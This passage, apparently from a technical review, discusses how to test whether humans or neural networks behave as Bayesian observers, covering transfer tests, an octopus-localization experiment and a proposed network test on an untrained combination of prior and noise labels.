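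The objection about adjustable priors is much weaker against the benchmarks in this field. When the reference comes from the sampling program, the experimenters fix its prior and likelihood before training starts, so they have nothing left to adjust. The objection becomes strong again when researchers choose between several priors after seeing the results, or fit the weight of a blend. It applies fully to language models because their training data have no stated prior.

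An example from Griffiths and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate Bayesian algorithms from other kinds. In an exemplar model, a person stores past cases and responds to a new one by averaging the stored cases, weighted by their similarity to it. The description contains no priors or likelihoods, but the stored cases act like samples from a prior and similarity acts like a likelihood. The list predictor for regression likewise stores the training vectors and weights each one by how well it fits the prompt, so it is both an exemplar model and the exact Bayesian method for the finite task prior.

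### Changing one ingredient at a time

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-optimal performance is a necessary but weak test. They show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine sensory cues almost optimally. With enough feedback, an observer could learn the best response to each situation and store it as if in a look-up table.

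They propose testing *transfer* instead. A Bayesian decision-maker keeps the prior, the likelihood and the payoffs separate, so it can replace one without relearning the others. In the detection task above, the best cut-off is 0.5 + log 2, or 1.19, if a correct "present" is worth half a point and signals occur half the time. It is also 1.19 if both kinds of correct answer are worth the same but signals occur a third of the time. We can't tell from an observer's choices in one condition which of these beliefs led to them.

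Changing only the payoffs can also help distinguish a Bayesian observer from one that uses a look-up table. If the value of a correct "present" doubles, the Bayesian should lower the cut-off by 0.69 at once, while the observer with the table will keep the old cut-off until new feedback corrects it. Doubling the odds of a signal should have the same immediate effect on a Bayesian who knows about the change.

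In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind with a new level of sensory noise. Participants had to find a hidden octopus on a screen, using a cloud of eight dots centred on its position. A black octopus and a white one had different typical positions, and the position of one varied more than that of the other. Participants learned these priors from feedback. For three blocks of 300 trials, the dots had a low or medium spread. The fourth block introduced a high spread, twice the medium one.

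The set-up implies exact weights that a Bayesian should place on the dots. The average of eight dots has an eighth of the variance of a single dot. For the octopus whose position varied more, the weight should fall from 0.85 at medium spread to 0.58 at high spread. For the other octopus, it should fall from 0.47 to 0.18.

In the first experiment, the 26 participants did not give the widely spread dots significantly less weight than the medium ones. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that one octopus varied more than the other. These participants lowered the weight immediately, but it stayed much higher than the optimum. A third experiment included all three spreads from the start, and the weights were still too high, so poor transfer can't be the only reason people fell short. An earlier, simpler experiment by Sato and Kording had found that people immediately transferred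 a new prior to a familiar level of noise.

The mixed results suggest that behaviour can be Bayesian in the direction of its adjustments but not in their size. *Are we really Bayesian* distinguishes between people giving less weight to less reliable information and weighting it optimally. For networks, a resolution ratio on the transfer condition would measure how close the weighting is to optimal.

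A comparable test for a network could use the slope example, with two labels at the start of each prompt. One label gives the prior variance, 1 or 4, and the other gives the noise variance, 0.25 or 1. After one observation at x = 1, the Bayesian estimate is the observed output multiplied by the prior variance and divided by the sum of the two variances.

| Prior variance | Noise variance | Multiplier | Used in training |
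|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | no |

On the untrained combination, a network that had learned a separate correction for each label and added them would use a multiplier of 0.64, whereas one that had learned what the labels mean would use 0.80. The training loss doesn't favour either answer, because the untrained combination has probability zero under the training prior. A perfectly trained network could therefore still use 0.64, and using 0.80 would be evidence that the network had learned the prior and the noise as separate factors.
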